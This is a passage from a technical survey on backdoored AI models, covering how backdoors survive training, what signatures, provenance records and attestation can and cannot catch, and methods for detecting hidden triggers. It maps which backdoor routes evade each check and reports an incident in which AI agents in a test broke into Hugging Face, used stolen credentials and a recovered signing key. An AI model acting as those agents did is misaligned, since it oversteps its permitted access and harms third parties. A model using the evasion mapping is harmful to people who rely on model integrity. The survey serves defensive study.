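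### Comparing the survival and removal experiments

| Experiment | Backdoors tested | Models | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Triggers aligned with clean gradients | Language models, 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | Two rounds of clean fine-tuning | ASR of 99–100% with old examples mixed in; 67% without them in one test |
| Guo and colleagues, latent attack | Backdoors in stable neurons | Small image networks and BERT | Five or ten tasks | ASR mostly around 90% |
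| Zhan and colleagues | Ordinary backdoors and PersistBD | Coding models, 3 to 30 billion weights | 3,000 clean updates, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning | ASR of 7–20% for ordinary backdoors, 22–76% for PersistBD |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary poisoned backdoors | Qwen3-8B | Two passes over the data to install B, then two to unlearn it | 56% erased by installing B, and nearly all the rest by unlearning it |

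The survival and removal results are compatible because they mostly concern different backdoors and different kinds of training. Huang and colleagues chose to study ordinary backdoors. Their success is a good reason to try the method on a suspect model, but it gives little assurance that the method would work on one backdoored with P-Trojan or PersistBD. The survival studies mostly tested what happens when developers train on clean data without trying to remove a backdoor.

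The effect of model size is also unclear. Backdoors persisted best in the largest models in *Sleeper Agents*, and Hu and colleagues saw a similar trend with poisoned pretraining data. But Cui and colleagues' rare-token backdoor survived best in the smallest model, and Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend. None of the models in the table has more than 30 billion weights, so extrapolating to the largest commercial models would be a guess.

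The training budgets were small as well. Much longer training on varied data might remove more of a backdoor than 3,000 updates did, as the drop to 2% on new recordings suggests. But clean training hardly affected the pretraining backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study, so developers can't rely on more training to remove a backdoor. How the attacker planted the backdoor seems to matter at least as much as how long the developer trains afterwards.

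## Verifying that a model has not been altered

Developers can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor, so they have good reason to check that nobody has added one. Integrity checks compare a model, or the record of how it was made, with what the publisher intended to release. These checks don't require knowing the trigger, and some can detect a change of a single bit, but they all need a trustworthy reference for the comparison.

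### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The most common choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 digests begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one, so comparing digests would reveal even the six-weight edit to the digit classifier.

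The expected digest has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change, because someone who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the digest published beside it. A mismatch also doesn't show what changed. Saving the same weights in another format alters the digest just as a backdoor would, so the original model's digest can't be used to confirm that a quantized copy hasn't been tampered with.

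A digital signature makes the expected digest much harder to fake. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. An attacker who changes the file would need the private key to produce a valid signature for the new digest.

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing all of them together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool writes a manifest listing each file's path and digest. The publisher then signs the manifest. Covering every file matters because checking only the weights file would miss an altered chat template or tokenizer. A careful check also rejects any file that the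 manifest doesn't list.

According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the signing tool works with models of any format or size. Publishers can sign with ordinary key pairs, certificates they issue themselves, or the public service Sigstore.

Sigstore avoids long-lived private keys, which can be lost or stolen. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The signer uses the key once and discards it. Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list in which outside observers can detect whether the operator has removed or rewritten an entry.

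The log arranges its digests in a tree. Each digest above the bottom level is computed from the two below it, so the top one covers the whole list. Proving that one entry is in a list of about a million (2²⁰) takes only 20 digests. A thief can still sign in the publisher's name, but a transparency log makes the false signature public, so the publisher can find it by monitoring the log.

The customer also has to specify whose signature they expect, because otherwise a malicious model with a stranger's valid signature would pass. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the verification command takes both the claimed identity and the identity provider.

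A familiar name on a hub is weaker evidence of a model's origin than a signature. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. Software that downloads a model by name could then fetch a file from the new owner. If the software required a signature from the original owner's identity, that file would fail the check.

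### Which hubs use signatures

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the signing project, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has published a guide for companies that produce or use models. The guide defines maturity levels for adopting signatures and uses NVIDIA as its example.

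Hugging Face displays SHA-256 digests for large files and lets publishers sign their uploads. A publisher can also add an OMS signature to a model's page as an ordinary file. But a signature protects only the customers who check it, and common model-loading software generally accepts unsigned models without a warning.

### Records of how a model was made

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording what happened before anyone signed the file. Its build provenance lists the file's digest, the platform that produced the file, and the source code, inputs and settings used. At level 1, this record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts, so that an engineer who controls those scripts can't forge the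 record.

For a model, the build is the training run, and the inputs include the training code, the dataset and any base model. If someone edits the weights between training and release, the digest of the released file won't match the one the platform recorded when training ended.

Provenance is less useful when an input was bad to begin with. If an attacker had slipped Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss calculation into a library, an accurate record might name the library and its version, but somebody would still have to notice that the code was malicious. The record might even omit the library, because even level 3 requires only a best-effort list of dependencies. Childress and colleagues cite a real case of this kind from December 2022, when attackers hijacked a dependency of the nightly builds of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

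A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for a model's datasets and base model. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good lists can quickly find which of its models used it. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A publisher can include digests and sign the list, but the signature only shows who made the list. The publisher could still leave out a dataset, or not know that a supplier had used it.

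The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its manifests to show the origin of photos and videos, but they can also describe models and datasets. A manifest contains signed statements about how a file was made, a digest that ties the statements to that file, and links to the manifests of its "ingredients", such as the base model. Customers can follow these links back through several companies, unless one of those companies has removed the manifest. A missing manifest is weak evidence of tampering because most model files never had one.

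### Comparing a model with its declared base

Many downloads are modified versions of a well-known model, so their digests can't match the original's. Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to compare each upload with the base model its publisher declares, and to show customers its provenance and audit status before they download it. As with edited embedding rows, a few large changes among many small ones are a sign of tampering.

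Suppose fine-tuning moves each of 12,000 neurons by 1% of its length, and an attacker then replaces seven of them, moving each by 100%. The average change rises only from 1.00% to 1.06%, which is easy to miss. But ranking the neurons by how much they changed puts the seven edited ones first by a wide margin.

Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model won't reveal a backdoor that the base already contains, because subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels it out. The comparison is also little help in detecting poisoned fine-tuning data, which can change weights as broadly as clean data does. If the publisher doesn't name the base model, the defender has to look for statistically unusual weights in the model alone, which is less reliable.

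### Checking what a server is running

A valid signature on a stored file doesn't prove that the server loaded that file. Remote attestation provides evidence of this from the hardware. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip combines the results:

new digest = H(old digest ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can't set the digest directly, so changing, removing or reordering any component changes the final value. To check the machine, a customer sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the digest. The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old reply. The customer then compares the digest with the value for approved software.

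Recent server processors and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can produce signed reports of this kind for a protected virtual machine, whose memory the server's administrator normally can't read or change. The hardware measures the software that starts the machine but doesn't automatically measure the model, so that software has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report.

Attestation could expose a malicious extension in the serving software, but the defender needs a complete list of approved software and has to revise the expected values after every update.

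Attestation at startup can miss later changes, such as a runtime edit or a flipped bit. It also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, and researchers with physical access have extracted such keys from some processors. A dishonest chip supplier, like the one Amgain and colleagues considered, could build a chip that contains part of the backdoor but still signs a normal report.

Customers who use a model over the internet usually have even less evidence for judging whether it has been altered. Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data.

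### Repeating or proving the training

Anyone with the dataset, code, settings and random seed could in principle train the model again and compare digests. A match would show that the publisher described the training accurately and that nobody edited the weights afterwards. But few customers could afford to do this for a large model. Rounding differences between chips also build up over many steps, so the second run needs the same hardware and software and a fixed order of calculations.

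Proof of learning requires less computation. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the training data used between them. A verifier repeats a few of these intervals and checks that each one ends close to the next saved checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 intervals and an attacker edited the weights during one of them, repeating 50 at random has a 5% chance of including the edited one. The verifier also has to tolerate small rounding differences, and researchers have exploited this tolerance to construct false proofs that pass.

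Zero-knowledge proofs could give stronger assurance by letting the trainer prove that the weights came from a particular dataset and training procedure without revealing the dataset. Generating the proof takes far more computation than training, so demonstrations have mostly used small models.

### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a company's web crawler collects 250 poisoned documents, enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The company records the dataset's digest, trains the model on a platform that meets SLSA level 3, and signs the finished checkpoint through Sigstore. A hospital downloads the model and runs every available check:

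- The files match the manifest, the signature belongs to the company, and the transparency log contains the entry.
- The provenance record names the code and dataset that the company really used, and the bill of materials agrees with it.
- The hospital's copy is identical to the company's base model.
- Attestation confirms that the hospital's server loaded this copy.
- An auditor repeats the training and gets the same digest.

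If a model already had a backdoor when its developers created it, it can pass all of these checks even when they work correctly. The checks establish only that two files or processes are the same, or that a particular party signed something. Google (2025), for example, describes its signing tool as a way to verify that an application is using exactly the model its developers created.

Banerjee and Aarne explain that poisoning is so difficult for this kind of defence because poisoned data affects what the model learns and leaves "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system, whereas security tools can flag a change to a program's code. The records would still help if somebody later identified the poisoned documents, because the company could use the dataset's digest to find every model that it had trained on them.

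Now suppose the training data was clean, but an intruder replaces the company's signed checkpoint on the download server with a copy in which a single neuron has been changed. Ordinary tests might well miss this edit, but the hospital's software computes a digest that doesn't match the signed one and rejects the file before the model processes any input. The intruder can sign the new file, but not as the company without taking over the company's signing identity.

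If an insider edits the checkpoint before the company signs it, the backdoored model will get a valid signature, so the training platform should record the digest as soon as training ends. Childress and colleagues describe scans that found dormant branches in models that had been harmless until a tampered tool exported them. A signature made after export would cover the added branch too. Customers should also verify the files each time a server loads them, because an intruder may gain access to their storage.

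The table assumes that the publisher's records are accurate, that the customer knows whose signature to expect, and that attestation covers both the weights and the serving software at startup. "With a clean reference" means the check works only if the defender has a trustworthy copy or list to compare with.

| Where the backdoor enters | Publisher's signature | Provenance record | Comparison with base | Attestation |
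|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Altered training code or runtime | Missed | With a clean reference | Missed | Missed |
| Weights edited between training and signing | Missed | Caught | With a clean reference | Missed |
| Branch added by an export tool or compiler before signing | Missed | With a clean reference | With a clean reference | Missed |
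| Weights, embedding row or chat template changed after signing | Caught | Caught | With a clean reference | Caught |
| Stranger's converted copy, with the stranger's own signature and records | Missed | Missed | With a clean reference | Missed |
| Weights designed to misbehave after quantization | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Malicious extension in the serving software | Missed | Missed | Missed | With a clean reference |
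| Weights changed in memory after startup | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Poisoned document or memory entry | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Some of these results depend on how the checks are used. If an attacker poisons a dataset after the company has recorded its digest, the provenance check will detect the change. A customer who insists on the original publisher's signature will reject the stranger's converted copy, along with every honest conversion. A company could sign a snapshot of its document index, but the index changes whenever people add documents, and the signature would cover any poison already in it.

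### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models reached the internet through a flaw in a package server, then used exposed user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software to run their own code on its production servers. OpenAI says they were trying to solve the test's tasks.

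Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company reported finding "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and said its container images and published packages were "verified clean". The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked either group.

The difference in wording may reflect what the company could compare. Hugging Face publishes its own packages, so it can know what their digests should be. But users often upload new versions of models, so a changed model file isn't suspicious by itself.

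Hugging Face gave a firmer answer on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says the agents accessed five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

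noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes how the company checked its software. Published images and packages matched their expected digests, and a review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code), branches or workflow changes. The matching digests are good evidence if Hugging Face kept the expected values somewhere the agents couldn't write. This is an important condition, because the agents had gained extensive access to its internal systems.

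OpenAI's report seems to contradict part of this account. It says the agents modified a private Hugging Face source repository, proposed a change and triggered an automated workflow, but none of this led to a merge, release or production deployment. The accounts are compatible if Hugging Face meant that it found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, which is how *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* words the finding.

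Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. OpenAI reinstalled compromised machines in its research environment and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage.

The agents had also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Someone with such credentials could replace a user's model, and the hub would display a correct digest for the replacement because it computes the digest from the uploaded file. A signature from a key or identity outside the hub would expose the change.

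In OpenAI's own systems, agents caused the package server to store their container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image. A machine that requested the trusted image by name would have received the agents' version, but could have detected the swap by checking the image against the original digest.

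The agents also obtained a key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. Days later, agents in another test recovered the key from files left on the server and created new credentials, which the server accepted. This key was not used to sign models, but someone who stole a model-signing key could similarly put a valid signature on a backdoored checkpoint.

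## Examining a model for a hidden backdoor

Signatures and build records can't reveal a backdoor that was already in a model when its developer signed it. A defender who doesn't trust a model's history has to look for evidence in the model itself, usually without knowing the trigger or payload and often without a clean copy for comparison.

### Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, gave the first general method for finding backdoors in image classifiers. It treats a trigger as a shortcut. Turning every picture into a "speed limit" sign normally means changing a large part of each one, but in a backdoored model a small sticker is enough. If a trigger T leads to the label t, then

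smallest change that turns any input into t ≤ size of T ≪ smallest change that turns any input into another label.

The method takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image. A mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ holds the new colours. The patched version of an image x is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

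and a program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

[sum of L(f(x′), t) over a set of clean images] + λ × |m|,

where |m| is the total of the mask's entries. The first part is low when the patch produces the label t. The second part penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two.

This gives one patch per label, and the last step looks for a patch that is much smaller than the others. Suppose five labels need patches of 58, 60, 64, 70 and 16 pixels. The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get 5.9, and flags any label whose patch is more than twice that amount below the median. The 16-pixel patch is 44 pixels below the median, or 7.4 times that amount, so the method flags its label.

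An earlier, simpler proposal was to look for a label that accounts for too many of the model's ordinary mistakes. This did worse, failing consistently on one of the infected traffic-sign models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the defender has some correctly labelled images, that most labels are uninfected and that the trigger works on nearly any input. It also needs a short list of labels to try. A language model has no such list, because the number of possible answers multiplies with every extra word. Searching for the trigger instead is no easier, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Neural Cleanse also can't adjust a word gradually, as it does with a pixel's colour.

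### What the TrojAI programme found

Another approach is to learn what backdoored models have in common. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) fed a fixed set of artificial images to each network and used its outputs to judge whether it had a backdoor. This avoids a new search for every model, but learning the patterns requires many clean and backdoored networks.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, tested both approaches in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and separate evaluation teams ran them on models kept back for testing. The programme focused on finished models, because organisations often acquire models without seeing how the supplier trained them.

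*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and did best on small models when the team had a reference set, but on large models the signs of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

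Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another. Adapting a method from image classifiers to text took a lot of new work, even if the basic idea was the same.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has only seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a backdoor. A reconstruction method may therefore find a small patch that controls a clean model, which is a real fault but not evidence of tampering.

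In a report dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They say that the number of possible inputs, and triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Eleven days later, Microsoft researchers posted a scanner that avoids searching all possible inputs, although it works mainly on triggers that are fixed phrases.

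### The Trigger in the Haystack

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files. It runs the model but doesn't train it, and it works without knowing the trigger or payload and without a clean copy of the model.

The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of what they read, and backdoored ones memorised the poison especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks each next word. When the payload was a fixed sentence, an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. When the payload was insecure code, the range was 42% to 51%.

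Next, the scanner looks for recurring text. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It then takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

The third step tests how the model reacts when each candidate x comes before an ordinary prompt. The scanner gives it a score,

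score(x) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. Each term measures a different effect:

- **Attention** is how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text.
- **Entropy** measures how varied the model's next words could be. If eight tokens are equally likely, it is about 2.1. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes the entropy towards zero.
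- **Divergence** is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is present, scaled by vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The entropy term also has penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

In the last step, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. To detect fixed payloads, it tries each candidate on 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

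The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, which makes a backdoor easier to find. One small model produced the payload about half the time when given a single token from a longer trigger, though other models required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words set off several backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

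### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Their scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed payload (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods on part of the fixed-payload set. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a second, dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

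| Model | Backdoored copies | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did this poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. The comparison with BAIT is only approximate, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so BAIT may have been tested on a slightly different set of models.

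In three of the five missed fixed-payload models, the scanner's top candidate was not the trigger but a piece of the payload, a hostile sentence repeated many times. The scanner therefore passed these models, although a person who read the text they leaked would probably have noticed the signs of poisoning.

Some of the test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-payload models were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner prompts the model to continue. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 documents that planted a backdoor were a tiny fraction of the training data, and a model might be much less likely to repeat them. The researchers also chose different score weights and a different final check for each type of payload. The scanner can be used without knowing the payload's wording, but someone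 has to decide what kinds of misbehaviour to measure.

Its main weakness is triggers that have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether poison leaks from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that output second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an investigator might well have seen the clue without recognising it. The test used simpler sampling than the full scanner, but it suggests that a topic or attitude leaks far less than a repeated phrase.

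Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers that owners insert to identify their models, and that the team hasn't tried it on models that handle images. The scanner probably also misses backdoors made by editing weights, because a closed-form edit uses no poisoned text for the model to memorise.

### Watching the model's internal state

A backdoored model has to represent the trigger internally before it can respond to the trigger. A linear probe is meant to detect that representation with a weighted sum, w · h, where h is the model's internal state and w is a fixed list of weights. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

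MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they could fit the probe without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They used the difference between the models' internal states on general pairs of contrasting statements. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning a random triggered input scored higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time.

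The probe still needs a triggered input to pass through the model. A defender who runs it on ordinary test prompts before release will probably find nothing, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result may not carry over to other model families or to attackers who know about the probe. The original models were also unusual because researchers had trained them to switch between two clearly different behaviors.

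Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by breaking an internal state into many separate features, a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language. Switching off certain other features did suppress the backdoor. Removing a feature that activates on the trigger therefore may not remove the behaviour.

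Both methods are easier to use when the defender already has some triggered prompts. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the defender knows the payload and wants to find a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produce the payload, then compared those changes with a sparse autoencoder's features to interpret them. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

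### Looking for signs in the weights

Weight analysis doesn't need the trigger to appear. TrojAI found that weight analysis worked poorly on large models. However, directly editing a model may leave a clearer trace in the weights than poisoned training, because the edit makes large changes to a few neurons.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on their own Lazarus edits, which rewrite a few dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer. They asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to each audit 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. Every audit was a fresh session of up to two hours with one checkpoint. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model but had no clean copy and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

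| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus but never cleared a checkpoint, even a clean one. Opus cleared most of the clean checkpoints, but also 41% of the edited ones. In this test, a flag from either auditor was strong evidence of an edit, while a "clean" verdict from Opus was fairly weak evidence that a model was unedited. If a company used these auditors to approve models automatically, Astra would approve almost nothing and Opus would approve many edited models.

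The team also turned the auditors' reasoning into a fixed detector. For each neuron in the last feed-forward layer, it measures the lengths of the gate, up and down vectors and looks for neurons that are extreme on all three. With these two "LLM-inspired" features, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints but also flagged 10 of 31 clean ones. Three further features, based on how Lazarus works, check whether a neuron's gate and up vectors point the same way, whether its down vector points towards a particular token, and whether the down vector is unusually long. With all five features, the detector still caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%), and false alarms fell to 3 of 31 (9.7%).

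With so few clean checkpoints, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The detection rate may also be too optimistic. The 114 edited checkpoints came from only six combinations of base model and trigger type, with 19 variants of each, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing, so most test checkpoints had close variants in the training set. The detector also examines only the last feed-forward layer, whereas when the agents in the TrojanMaxxing study edited one model, they changed mostly its first language layers.

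Dabholkar and colleagues ran a similar audit on their TrojanMaxxing models, which AI agents had edited to respond to a faint image pattern. The auditing agent could read the weights but couldn't run the model or see a clean copy. It flagged every edited model and no clean ones. It found a few layers with unusually large weights between smooth neighbours, signals passing through otherwise dormant channels, and output weights that favoured words such as "Safe".

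This result is better than either auditor's on Lazarus, but the study had only seven finished edited models. A method that catches only two-thirds of such edits would have about a 6% chance of catching all seven. The account of the audit also omits the number of clean models, so the zero false positives are hard to interpret.

Adapters are easier to scan because they contain only the changes to a model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses a spectral test, which breaks each matrix of changes into independent directions and measures how strong each one is. The researchers calibrated the test for three base models, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each. The poisoned adapters had a consistent pattern, and the test clearly separated them from the harmless ones on all three models. It doesn't require running a model, so a hub could use it to scan thousands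 of uploads. But the calibration used known types of poisoning on matched adapters, so a new base model would need its own reference set, and a new attack might not share the pattern.

### Why most flagged models would be clean

A detector that looks accurate in a balanced experiment can still be of little use for scanning a model hub, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose a hub runs the five-feature detector on 10,000 uploaded checkpoints, 10 of which contain a Lazarus edit.

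| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 970 | 9,020 | 9,990 |

The detector flags about 980 checkpoints, of which only 9 are edited. In symbols, the chance that a flagged checkpoint is edited is

(0.001 × 0.914) / (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.9%.

The scan still helps, because a flagged checkpoint has a nearly 1 in 100 chance of having been edited, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan and about 1 in 10,000 for a checkpoint that isn't flagged. But a hub that removed everything the scan flagged would remove more than 100 clean checkpoints for each edited one.

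The sensible next step is to run a slower test on the flagged models. If Astra audited all 980 at the rates in the table above, it would flag about 7 edited checkpoints and 9 clean ones, few enough for people to investigate. The audits could take nearly 2,000 hours in total. These counts assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful because both use the same weights and the detector's features came partly from the auditors.

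The first detector's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is that low, researchers would have to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The Haystack scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a real false-positive rate as high as 20%.

A flag is much more likely to be correct when the defender already has reason to suspect the model. If an intruder had access to a company's storage and there is an even chance that they edited the checkpoint, a flag from the same detector raises that probability to about 90%. These tests are therefore more useful for investigating a particular model than for screening a whole hub on their own.

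### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors could lower these error rates, but they can't catch every backdoor if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), with separate results for testers who can only submit inputs (black-box access) and those who can also read the weights (white-box access).

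The black-box result applies to any classifier, however its developer trained it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input:

f′(x) = the payload if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise.

The attacker holds the private key, so they can slightly change any input to make it contain a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which f′ and f differ would have forged a signature, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make new ones. But someone who inspects the model may find the part that checks signatures, so this result doesn't cover white-box tests.

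The white-box result is stronger but covers much simpler models. The main one uses random Fourier features. Its first layer computes cosines of random weighted sums, and training adjusts only the next layer. An honest developer draws the random weights from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same except along one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of nearly every cosine, which reverses the model's answer. Without the secret direction, no efficient test can distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one, even with all the weights and the training data.

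This proof relies on the hardness of continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography. A similar result for a simple network with one random hidden layer relies on the hardness of finding a sparse hidden pattern in noisy data. These results rule out an efficient detector that works on every type of model, but they don't cover a transformer whose layers have all been trained, and they don't show that Lazarus is undetectable.

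The algorithmic advances of 2026 don't refute these assumptions. PostQuantum.com reported in September that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had factored an 896-bit RSA number with Claude's help. That weakens signatures with short RSA keys, but the black-box proof works with any secure signature scheme. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, posted in October, solves a central logic problem faster than researchers had thought possible. Its running time still isn't polynomial, which is what "efficient" means in these theorems. Faster algorithms may force an attacker to use larger keys or models, but only an efficient algorithm for the underlying problems would break the assumptions behind the proofs.

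A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer for an input (a, b) is 2a + 3b, and a backdoored model gives it for almevery input but outputs 100 for the trigger (4, 1). To get the answer for (4, 1) without submitting it, the defender picks a random shift, say (7, −2), and submits (11, −1) and (7, −2). The model returns 19 and 8, whose difference, 11, is the correct answer for (4, 1). Repeating this with other shifts and taking the median protects against an occasional wrong answer.

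The guarantee depends on the task, not the model, so it holds even for undetectable backdoors. It covers tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. A more resource-intensive version, which repairs the whole model, covers functions made up mostly of a few strong periodic patterns. Writing code and answering questions have no known structure of this kind, and nobody can reconstruct the answer to one request by subtracting the answers to two random ones.

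For language models, the evidence that backdoors can be removed without first being detected comes from experiments rather than proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its internal state is disturbed. In the models tested, it improved backdoor removal without using the trigger.

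## Detecting changes in a model's behaviour

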